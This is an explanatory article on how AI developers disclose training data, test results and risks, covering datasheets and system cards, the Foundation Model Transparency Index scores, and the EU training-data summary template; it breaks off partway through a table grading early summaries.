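# Disclosure of AI training data, test results and risks as shared evidence for regulators, developers and users

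## What AI developers disclose, to whom, and why

In AI governance, disclosure means that a company that builds an AI model tells outsiders what data the model learned from, how it performed in tests, and what harm it has done or could do. Companies publish some of this information on websites and give some only to regulators, or to customers under contract. Outsiders depend on disclosure because they can learn little by examining the product. A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, and even a skilled user who questions it for weeks cannot reliably establish which books, web pages or private messages it was trained on.

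Supporters of disclosure often hope it will help people act on AI risks as well as inform the public. A disclosure standard is a fixed list of what developers must report and in what form. If every developer reported the same facts in the same form, regulators could spot outliers, companies could copy safeguards that work, and customers could refuse products that lack them. Even if developers comply, however, a standard may not help these groups act together on AI risks.

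### The information and the documents

Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. The classic document for it is the datasheet, which describes why a single dataset exists, what it contains, where it came from and how people may use it. For the huge mixtures of data used to train today's chatbots, EU and Californian law instead require a training-data summary, a public description of the sources and kinds of data.

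Developers publish test results in a system card, a public document released with a new model (some companies call it a "model card" or "model report"). Each result comes from an evaluation, a test with a defined task and scoring method.

Developers disclose risks and incidents in several kinds of documents. Before release, a developer may publish a framework explaining how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks, as California's SB 53 requires of large developers. After release, it may issue incident reports and accounts of misuse. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) cites a September 2026 report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, on threats it had disrupted, including a domestic surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards.

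Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society together to write guidance on responsible AI, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to assess 13 developers for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*. It concluded that the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI models, but does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

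### From datasheets to system cards

The datasheet is an import from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for machine learning, with questions in seven groups:

- Motivation: why does the dataset exist, who made it and who paid?
- Composition: what does each item consist of, and how many are there? Is the set a sample of something larger? Does it hold confidential or sensitive material, and could someone identify individual people from it?
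- Collection: how and when did the creators obtain the data, and what did they pay the people who gathered it? Did the people in the data receive notice, did they consent, and can they withdraw consent?
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what did the creators remove or change, and did they keep the raw version?
- Uses: what have people done with the dataset, and what should nobody do with it?
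- Distribution: who gets it, and under what licence?
- Maintenance: who corrects errors, and how long may anyone keep the data about people?

When Gebru and colleagues tried an early version of their datasheet questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section. The researchers therefore spread them through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking outright whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead. A datasheet is the dataset creator's own account, and the researchers did not intend it to prove what the dataset contains.

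Model cards followed within months. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed them in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they posted that October and presented at a conference the following January. They were reacting to failures that came to light only after companies had deployed their models, such as commercial face recognition that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT. They proposed a record of one to two pages with nine parts: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The analyses should give scores for each group and for combinations of groups, such as women with darker skin. In the template's training data section, they concede that the information "may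 not be possible to provide in practice".

Disclosure about training data has remained brief, while disclosure about nearly everything else has grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, with chapters on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, the model's conduct when it works as an agent, its honesty and its possible welfare. The account of training data takes up less than a page, listing public information from the internet, "public and private datasets" and synthetic data from other models, then describing the company's web crawler.

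The change of name from model card to system card reflects an argument about where risk arises. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the view that it arises in the whole system of data, model and product, so a business adopting AI needs more than a description of the model. In Anthropic's card, for example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share identical weights, the numbers that make up the model, and differ only in the safeguards around them. Yet *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, defines a model as its architecture and parameters alone, which makes the two products one model. The draft leaves whole systems to future work because documentation practice at that level is less mature. That is a fair reason, but it means that the most developed common template does not cover the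 systems people actually use.

### Who reads, and what they have to decide

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a company should first ask who will read a document and what that reader has to decide. Results on standard tests may help a customer or a researcher but mean little to an investor or a policymaker, and no single report will satisfy them all. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which is also a client of Allison-Hope, and their article promotes the organisation's own draft recommendations. Their point still seems right when the main audiences are compared.

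| Audience | Decision | Information that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Whether a developer has broken a rule; whether the rules need to change | Facts specific enough to set against a legal duty |
| Other developers | Whether to copy a test or safeguard, or prepare for the same attack | Methods, failures, observed misuse |
| Downstream providers, which build products on another company's model | Whether to build on this model, and what protections to add | Limits, known faults, treatment of customers' data |
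| Users | Whether to rely on an answer; what to type in | Sources, degree of confidence, what happens to their data |
| Rights holders, such as authors and publishers | Whether to license, object or sue | Whether their own works are in the training data |
| Researchers | Whether a published result holds up; what to study next | Enough detail to repeat the test |

Users get the least from current disclosure practices. In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build it or build products with it, and 56 policymakers. Only 29% of users knew of system cards or had used one, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers. Only 28% of users thought current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders. The policymaker sample was small and came mostly through the research team's own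 contacts, so its figures are somewhat less reliable than the gap between users and builders.

A longer system card would not be more useful to ordinary consumers. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) expect full disclosures about training data to overwhelm them, much as the 50 different forms in an American home loan do. They would rather equip journalists, academics and non-profits to interpret the disclosures. Rights holders have a different problem. A novelist can easily understand the statement "Our data includes copyrighted works", but she can't learn from it whether her own novel was included.

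Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft that the organisation put out for testing in July, concern the company as a whole and not any one model. They have four parts:

- On governance, a company explains how its board oversees AI, what expertise the directors have, and whether executives' performance reviews take AI outcomes into account.
- Strategy covers where risks concentrate along the supply chain (the origin of training data is one example), what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses, and the effects on workers, human rights and the environment.
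- Under the management of impacts, risks and opportunities, the company describes how problems reach the board, who audits its systems and what remedy people have when something goes wrong.
- Metrics and targets come last, with an acknowledgement that measures for AI are still at an early stage.

A fact belongs in the report if it is material, meaning that omitting or obscuring it would be likely to sway the decisions of the report's main readers. This test comes from financial reporting. The company should leave out immaterial facts, because padding hides what matters. But the company makes this judgement itself, and two developers with the same practice could reach opposite conclusions. The draft is therefore not a disclosure standard, and Partnership on AI instead presents it as an "AI dimension" for existing financial and sustainability reports. An annex matches types of document to types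 of reader, and lists system cards and incident reports as primarily useful to regulators, business customers and developers, insurers and safety researchers. It has no separate columns for ordinary users or rights holders.

### Public or confidential, voluntary or compulsory

Disclosures also differ in who may read them and in whether the developer had a choice. A datasheet that a research group posts alongside its data is public and voluntary, while a training-data summary under EU law is public but compulsory. Developers must also give technical documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, but these are confidential. A company's private warning to a rival about an attack is voluntary. System cards now fall between voluntary and compulsory. Anthropic publishes its evaluations under its own safety policy, but it brings in outside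 testers under a compliance framework that it wrote for California's law and the EU's code of practice.

The case for secrecy is strongest for fine detail. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats publication as the ideal but accepts that competitors could free-ride on the most detailed material and that people subject to an algorithm's decisions could use it to game the algorithm. One model for handling this is the court protective order, which lets only the other side's lawyers and experts see a trade secret. Their analysis can help determine how much the public sees later. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) would similarly reserve demographic data about users for auditors and agencies.

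Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to contain less than those for customers or regulators, with all of them drawn from a fuller internal record. Using a common form for many audiences seems sensible, but it means nobody outside the company sees whether the extracts agree. Partnership on AI finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws both increasingly favour confidential disclosure.

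### From disclosure to joint action

Regulators, companies and users can act together on a disclosure only if developers use the same terms, readers can compare the reports, somebody checks them, and somebody does something as a result. To see how much this demands, suppose a developer trains its new chatbot on people's conversations with the old one.

A developer that describes its training data as "private datasets" may be accurate, but the phrase would tell almost nobody anything. "User data" is better, but could mean conversations, uploaded files or only users' thumbs-up ratings of replies. "With consent" could mean that users opted in or only that they did not opt out. The datasheet questions on notice, consent and withdrawal would elicit most of these details if every developer interpreted them the same way. Governments have not made that easy. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*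 (Howell and Ifayemi, 2024) compared the documentation requirements in eight policy frameworks, and its publisher, Partnership on AI, warned of an "inconsistent patchwork".

The first company's competitor also trains on conversations, but only on replies that users rated. It classifies these replies as "feedback", so it reports that it does not train on conversations. Anyone comparing the two reports will conclude that the more candid company has the worse practice.

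A privacy regulator could resolve this, though not from the reports alone. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as Shen and colleagues summarise it, a company must tell people what it will use their data for when it collects the data. The regulator would therefore compare the disclosure with the notice that users saw. It would also need the consent records and probably the training data, because questioning a model cannot reveal whether users consented. An individual user has fewer ways to check. She can try to make the chatbot repeat her own words, but if it doesn't, that proves little, since models can retain text that they do not readily reproduce. She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a way to find out whether a given item is in the training set. They know of no current policy that requires it.

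Test results are also hard to check. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, and that similar practices were common across the industry. A legal mandate does not guarantee accuracy either. Shen and colleagues recall that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled food labels and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later gave up random sampling.

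If the regulator establishes the facts, it can open a case or make clear to the whole industry what a proper notice looks like. A business customer has a narrower concern. A hospital group that wants to build an appointment assistant on the model, for example, may need to know whether its patients' messages will be used to train the next version. A public statement about past consumer conversations doesn't answer that. The hospital group needs a contractual promise, a retention period, and ideally a test of whether the model repeats what people have told it. With these it can sign, insist that its data be excluded, or choose another supplier if there is one. Shen and colleagues point out that disclosure puts little market pressure on a practice that every supplier shares.

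If a developer discloses that it trains on user conversations, a competitor might advertise that it doesn't, or decide that conversations are worth having and start collecting more of them. Shen and colleagues note that American law also lets a company sue a competitor whose deceptive claims have harmed it, and an AI company could try this against a rival that describes its data falsely. The first developer can foresee these responses, and knows that an honest description of its training data invites lawsuits. Shen and colleagues argue that vagueness is the rational choice when the penalty for it is smaller than the likely damages.

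These responses reinforce one another only if everyone is responding to the same fact. If the regulator rules that rated replies count as conversations, the hospital can write that definition into its contract. The competitor, facing both the ruling and the contract term, then has good reason to correct its report and offer users the same way to refuse. If instead the regulator receives the details in confidence, the hospital gets a private assurance and the competitor reads only "private datasets", each may still act, but without knowing what the developer told the others.

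## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: how much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they publish. A foundation model is a model that people can adapt to many tasks, roughly what EU law calls a general-purpose AI model. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT ask the same 100 yes-or-no questions about each developer's flagship model and give one point for each yes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers an average score of just under 41, down from 58 the year before. This third edition came out in December 2025, and no newer one had appeared by early December 2026.

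### How a company gets its score

The 2025 edition divides its questions, called indicators, into three groups. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests, risks and release. The last 36, called "downstream", cover how people use the model and what the company does when they misuse it. Two of the upstream indicators are directly relevant to a developer that trains its chatbot on users' conversations. They cover the five largest sources of user data in the training set and how those users learn that their data is included.

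In spring 2025 the team contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed to write a report answering every indicator. The team itself wrote reports for six others that it thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The remaining ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined or did not reply, and one of the ten said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

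For the six reports it wrote, the team searched company websites, papers and model cards, and ran an AI agent over the same sources. On an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the team had missed, and on 8 it missed material that the team had found. So even specialists who spend weeks looking can overlook a good deal of what a company has published.

In the 2024 edition, for example, a company could earn a point by disclosing the size of the data used to build its model. It had to give a figure in suitable units, to at least one significant figure, and separate text from images or other kinds of data. Stanford CRFM, the centre that houses the index, recorded IBM's answer for its Granite model in *IBM* (2024) as 2.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

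Two researchers scored each answer separately. They agreed about 85% of the time that year and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then received its scores and could contest them, by email or in video meetings, before approving the final report. IBM got its point for data size, and the published report notes that IBM had already released the figure elsewhere.

Companies can raise their scores substantially by contesting them. In 2025, companies clarified or corrected their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. A company that can spare staff for this will score higher than an equally open company that can't.

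### What the three editions found

| Edition | Developers | Who compiled the answers | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The research team | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint entry), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the team for the other six | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

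IBM earned every upstream point in 2025, so companies that keep their models' ingredients secret do so by choice, not technical necessity. But the models IBM is open about are fairly small. The company says one Granite model cost about $10 million. Wan and colleagues observe that developers are most secretive about the models that, by outside estimates, took the most computing power to train.

Most companies disclose little about their training data, their computing power, how much people use their models, and what effects that use has. Companies earned only 15% of the available points for disclosing basic properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages, and 31% for disclosing how they acquired it. Only IBM named the sources it licenses. Companies earned 26% on computing power. Only IBM and Writer, which sells models to businesses, disclosed how much computing power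 the final training run took, and ten of the 13 companies gave none of the key information on environmental impact.

Companies scored 25% on information about use, and none published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. Anthropic came closest to describing use, with studies of what people ask its models to do. Companies scored 29% on information about effects, which the index assesses through questions about who uses a model and in which products.

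These scores are low compared with the 69% that companies earned on their rules for acceptable use, or the 75% on protections for businesses that build on their models. Companies tend to publish what the law requires or what helps customers use the product. But information about training data can help a copyright plaintiff, and details of computing power can help a competitor.

Test results help sell products, and 12 of the 13 developers published results showing their models' capabilities. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a high score is due to the answers being in that data.

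Developers also lose points for publishing late or not at all. One indicator requires a developer to test for risks before release and publish the results when the model is released. AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point. Google, scored on Gemini 2.5, and Meta, scored on Llama 4, did not. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but never released a technical report. Its Llama 2 report had listed the kinds of behaviour that Meta restricted, but the team found no similar disclosure for Llama 4.

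Two narrower studies suggest that developers still disclose little about their training data. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. *ES-Trace* (2026) found that the model cards of 26 models that can write code largely omitted six of 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, mostly those concerning labour and social effects. Neither study used the index's indicators, so their results can't substitute for a 2026 score. Wan and colleagues expect companies to disclose more in later editions of the index because of a new EU requirement to publish a summary of training data.

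### Did transparency really fall?

Stanford HAI announced the 2025 results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), but most of the 17-point drop in the average score comes from a change in which companies the team scored. Among the nine developers in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, the average fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49. The other 11 points come from the loss of five developers that had averaged 63 in 2024 and the addition of four (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) that averaged 22 in 2025.

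Six companies have scores from all three years:

| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The scores of all six companies fell in 2025, by 11 points on average, but their average was still 7 points higher than in 2023. AI21 Labs and Amazon account for all of that gain. The average score of the other four fell from 44.5 in 2023 to just over 38 in 2025.

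Some of the fall since 2024 must come from changes to the index itself. For 2025 the team wrote 55 new indicators, reworked 36 and kept only 9 as they were. Many became harder to meet. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, even if the description was incomplete. It now has to list the abilities it trained for in the later stages of development. A developer that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points.

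The team also changed how it collected answers. Anthropic and the French company Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. That year, reports the team wrote scored 25 on average, compared with 54 for reports companies wrote, partly because only a company can disclose unpublished information. Mistral's score fell the most, by 37 points, and the company had also switched its flagship from a model anyone could download to a closed one.

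Among the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years, the average score barely changed, from 56 to 54. That average is misleading because IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, while the other five all fell. The median dropped from 56 to 41. Leaving out Anthropic and Mistral may also hide some decline, since a company that refuses to write a report is being less transparent.

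The best evidence that companies became more secretive is that some stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed, which a stricter marking scheme can't explain. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but gave no figure for its 2025 model. It also stopped reporting training computation, energy use and carbon emissions. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power.

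Roughly two-thirds of the 17-point drop in the average score reflects the change in which companies were scored. The rest comes from a mix of harder indicators, fewer company-written reports and real withdrawal of information, and no one can separate these causes using the published scores. I would put more weight on the growing gap between companies than on the average, but the average is what people cite. In November 2026, Smith and colleagues cited the 17-point decrease to support a statement that companies have not improved over time.

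### Does scoring change what companies publish?

The 2024 edition offers the strongest evidence that the index leads companies to disclose more. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies for reports for the first time. The 14 companies that took part disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. AI21 Labs published its first model card for the model under review. Writer disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days, using 812 megawatt-hours of electricity. OpenAI added only a clarification about detecting text written by its model.

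Many of these facts first appeared in reports written for the index, so most would probably not have come out at the same time otherwise. It is less clear that the scores motivated the companies. Six of the 14 had never been scored before, and they averaged only a point less than the eight that had. If a poor public score in 2023 had shamed companies into openness, the eight should have been further ahead. The comparison is rough, because the newcomers included more developers of open models, who tend to score higher. Still, it suggests that a direct request with a list of questions did more to prompt disclosure than the earlier ranking.

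Other research also suggests that developers disclose more when asked. Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, contacted developers about the overlap between training data and test questions and obtained new information on three models. Bommasani and colleagues also point to audits of face recognition, where public scrutiny seems to have changed the products. A year after researchers exposed large gaps in accuracy between demographic groups in three companies' systems, those systems had improved considerably. Two systems that the first audit had not covered still had gaps about as large as those it had found in the other three.

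The index's effect on AI developers may not last. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Some disclosures were not repeated for the next model, including AI21 Labs' figures for computation, energy and carbon.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one, which would explain why large developers respond to the index only to a limited extent. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures, although Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators.

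This is plausible, but it is a guess about motives. Embarrassment did not stop Meta's score from falling 29 points in a year, or xAI from finishing joint last.

A developer's customers may affect how much it publishes more than its rank does. The four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 in 2025, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds on a model takes on some of the model's risks and can ask about them before it signs, and some companies told the Index team in 2024 that they took part because of customers' requests. But Amazon, one of the four, scored 39, so selling mainly to businesses does not guarantee a high score.

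IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* advertises IBM's score of 95 and its 23-point lead over the next-best model. CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with IBM and Google. The research team discloses these partnerships and says they did not affect the scores.

### What a point is worth

A company earns a point by answering a question to the required standard, even if the answer is not reassuring or nobody has verified it. On training with user data, Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives IBM the point for stating that it does not collect customers' prompts from its business platform to train Granite. A company that trained on every conversation could earn the same point by naming the sources. This is right for a measure of transparency, but it means that a high score is not a sign of good conduct.

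Developers can sometimes earn a point without disclosing any new fact about the model. Since 2025, a developer that rents its computers can earn the point for energy use by stating that it doesn't have the figure and naming the supplier that does. Some of the improvement in 2024 came from companies stating that they used no outside workers to prepare data. Those statements are useful, but they provide no information about pay or conditions at companies that do use such workers.

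The index also weights every point equally. A company gets one point for naming its web crawler and one for disclosing how much computation it used to train the model, though a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would care far more about the computation. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, complained that the first edition largely measured whether a project had documented very specific things in a format the index's researchers had not fully explained. It also found that they had wrongly marked the developers of the open model BLOOM-Z as not reporting who owned the computers they used.

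The team has since answered part of this criticism by publishing the standard for each point and, in 2025, an example answer for each. This made companies' answers easier to compare, but also easier to tailor to the scoring. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples.

The researchers can check whether an answer meets the standard, but they can't see the training data or computer logs behind it. If IBM had trained on 5 trillion tokens and reported 2.5 trillion, it would still have earned its point. Companies that write their own reports also choose which model counts as their flagship, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company could pick its most transparent model instead of its most important one.

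For a regulator or a business customer, the individual answers are more useful than the total score. A hospital choosing a supplier can compare two companies' statements about user data and see where either refused to answer. In Anthropic's entry, the reason given for not answering 27 of the 100 indicators is that the information is proprietary.

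## The EU template for summarising training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, even if the model is open-source. Companies must answer the questions in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025. By early December 2026, researchers had found 80 completed summaries. The large commercial developers now publish them, but mostly in terms too general for an author or a privacy regulator to act on.

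### What the template asks

The template is a six-page Word document in three parts. It covers data used at every stage of training, from initial training on huge amounts of text to fine-tuning. It leaves out material that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on it.

In the first part, the company identifies itself, the model and the date of its EU release. It then ticks a size band for each type of data:

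| Type of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Top band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

The company also describes the kinds of content, the languages and the latest date on which it collected data.

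The second part covers each data source in turn, starting with public datasets, which someone else compiled and anyone can download free. The company must name and link to each "large" public dataset. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the company used of that type, such as text or images. At most 33 text datasets can pass that threshold, and the company may describe smaller datasets in general terms.

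The company ticks yes or no to show whether it licensed data from rights holders, and says whether that data is text, images, audio or video. It doesn't have to name the rights holders. For other private datasets, such as those from data brokers, it names only those the public already knows about and describes the others.

The template requires more detail about data collected by crawlers, which are programs that visit websites and copy their pages. The company must name its crawlers, give the period of collection, and explain how the crawlers treat paywalls and robots.txt, a file stating what crawlers may take from a website. It must also list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it scraped from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

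This list has a large gap. Many developers get web pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit's free archive of the web, as well as from their own crawlers. The template treats Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a company can name it and link to it without listing any of the millions of websites it contains.

The template has two yes-or-no questions about user data, one on whether the company trained on people's interactions with the AI model and one on whether it trained on data from its other products. If the company used data from other products, it describes those products in general terms. The template doesn't require the company to say how many people's data it used or whether they consented. It also leaves out data that customers supply to fine-tune a model for their own purposes, so a hospital group choosing a supplier wouldn't learn from the summary how the supplier treats such data.

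The company names any other AI models on the market that generated its synthetic training data. The Commission wants people to be able to see when one developer has trained on the output of another's model. A final question covers data from all other sources, such as books the company scanned itself.

The third part covers how the company processed the data. EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out of text and data mining, and the company explains how it respected those opt-outs. It also describes in general terms how it removed illegal content.

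### Rights holders' needs and trade secrets

Under the AI Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" but not "technically detailed", and the Commission should take account of trade secrets. The Commission therefore decided to require specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law. It requires the most detail about public datasets, because their contents are public anyway, and the least about licensed data, because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know what they licensed.

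That reasoning holds for a news agency that negotiated its own licence. It is weaker for a novelist whose publisher licensed its whole catalogue, since she may not have seen the contract. The template doesn't help her with crawled data either. The Commission decided that a list of individual works would go beyond a "summary", and her website is unlikely to be among the top 10% of domains. The Commission recommends but does not require that a company tell rights holders, on request, whether it scraped domains it left off the list.

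The Commission also lets companies keep confidential their exact mixture of sources and how they select their data. Open Future, a European think tank, found that the official template shared much of the structure of its own earlier blueprint, including the categories of data source. But in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it objected that the Commission had replaced exact figures for size and composition with broad ranges. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports that 38 organisations of creators and rights holders also complained that they would get too little information to exercise their rights.

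In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Warso and Keller argue that even a properly completed summary would not give away secrets, because all the major developers train on more or less the same public data. They expect the domain lists to be nearly identical. If they are right, competitors would gain little from the lists, and companies have more reason to worry about copyright claims than about losing secrets. Nobody can test this prediction until several large developers publish their lists.

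The case for secrecy is stronger for data selection. If everyone starts with the same web pages, a developer's advantage may lie in which pages it keeps. But some critics most want to know how developers make that choice. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of contents can't show why a company chose them or how anyone could contest the choice. For example, Orr says outsiders don't know how the big developers' crawlers decide which pages to collect first. Research on other crawlers suggests that such decisions can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. The template covers how a crawler behaves at a paywall but not how it ranks pages, and it expressly excludes "data selection practices" from the question about illegal content. Finer size bands and longer domain lists would not answer Orr's objection.

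### An open summary and a commercial one

Apertus is a Swiss family of open models published with their training data. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5 and dates from 17 July. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates from 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market.

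| Question | Apertus 1.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | Top band, with a figure of 17 trillion tokens | Top band |
| Large public datasets | 18 names, with links and licences | Common Crawl |
| Licensed data | No | A third box, "Other", which OpenAI added to the form |
| Other private datasets | No | Yes, from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawling | Yes, without details | GPTBot; kinds of website but no domain names |
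| Interactions with the model | No | No |
| Data from other products | No | Yes, including ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | Yes, without details | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models |

A rights holder can follow the links in the Apertus summary, download the datasets and search them for her work, or find someone with the skills to do it. This is close to the membership access that Shen and colleagues wanted. Such access matters more because the Swiss team trained Apertus not to reproduce long passages. On average, the team excluded one token in 50 from the text the model had to predict, which is meant to keep it from memorising longer passages. An author who asks the model to repeat her book will therefore probably not get the text, even if the book is in the training data.

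She can also find weaknesses in how Apertus handles opt-outs. The team removed websites that had opted out by January 2025, including from crawls going back to 2013. It reused the same list for version 1.5, although some of that version's data is from as late as April 2026. A publisher that opted out in the summer of 2025 therefore has good reason to ask whether the team removed its pages. The Swiss institute also ticked "yes" for crawlers but didn't name the crawler or any domains, although the template requires this information.

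The same rights holder learns from OpenAI that the crawler is called GPTBot and that she can block it through robots.txt, which helps with future models. For the model already trained, OpenAI says that the most relevant domains include academic repositories, "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals". She can't tell whether her site is among them. She also can't tell whether OpenAI has paid anyone for training data, because it says only that it has "broad partnerships" which may include access to archives.

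A privacy regulator would look first at the two questions about whether the provider trained on users' interactions with the model or with the provider's other products. The Swiss institute answers no to both, and it has published the code of its filter for personal information, so a regulator could test the filter. OpenAI answers no for interactions "with the AI model" and yes for its other products, which it names as ChatGPT and Codex. It says it may train on people's interactions with those products unless they have opted out.

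OpenAI's "no" may be literally true, since the public couldn't talk to GPT-6 Astra before its release. But anyone who copies only that answer into a spreadsheet will record that OpenAI doesn't train on conversations. The same pair of answers for an earlier model misled one careful reader, Maynard, who concluded in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that OpenAI used data from ChatGPT and Codex but not logs of interactions with its models. A regulator could at least use the summary to decide what to ask next, such as how many people's conversations OpenAI used and on what legal basis.

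For a researcher, the Apertus summary is a starting point for rebuilding the training set, though in July the Swiss team had yet to publish some of the code for version 1.5. OpenAI's summary offers much less, but it includes details missing from the system card for GPT-5.5, the model in Maynard's comparison. The card's short passage on training data referred only to public information, partners, users and human trainers (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) adds size bands and names Common Crawl, the crawler and the earlier model that produced some of the synthetic data.

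A researcher can also compare the GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra summaries, which have almost identical wording but different crawling dates. OpenAI gives a period from about 2018 to December 2025 for GPT-5.5, but the period for GPT-6 Astra starts in about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Either someone else's crawler collected some of this data or the dates refer to something other than collection. OpenAI doesn't explain which, and this matters because pages that someone else compiled may belong under a different question in the template.

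### Grading the first five summaries

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla have developed a method that gives each summary one grade for transparency and another for usefulness (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*). Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines accessibility (how easily people can find and navigate the document) and comprehension (whether its intended readers can understand it).

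Each summary's score combines 242 checks. An evaluator scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights the result by importance. The evaluator skips checks that don't apply, averages the scores within each section of the template, and then averages across sections. One researcher scored each summary and another verified the scores.

The team searched for summaries published by 12 January 2026, five months after the duty took effect. It used search engines and AI search tools, and went through model pages, company legal pages and technical reports. It found nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI, and only five documents in all:

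| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A |
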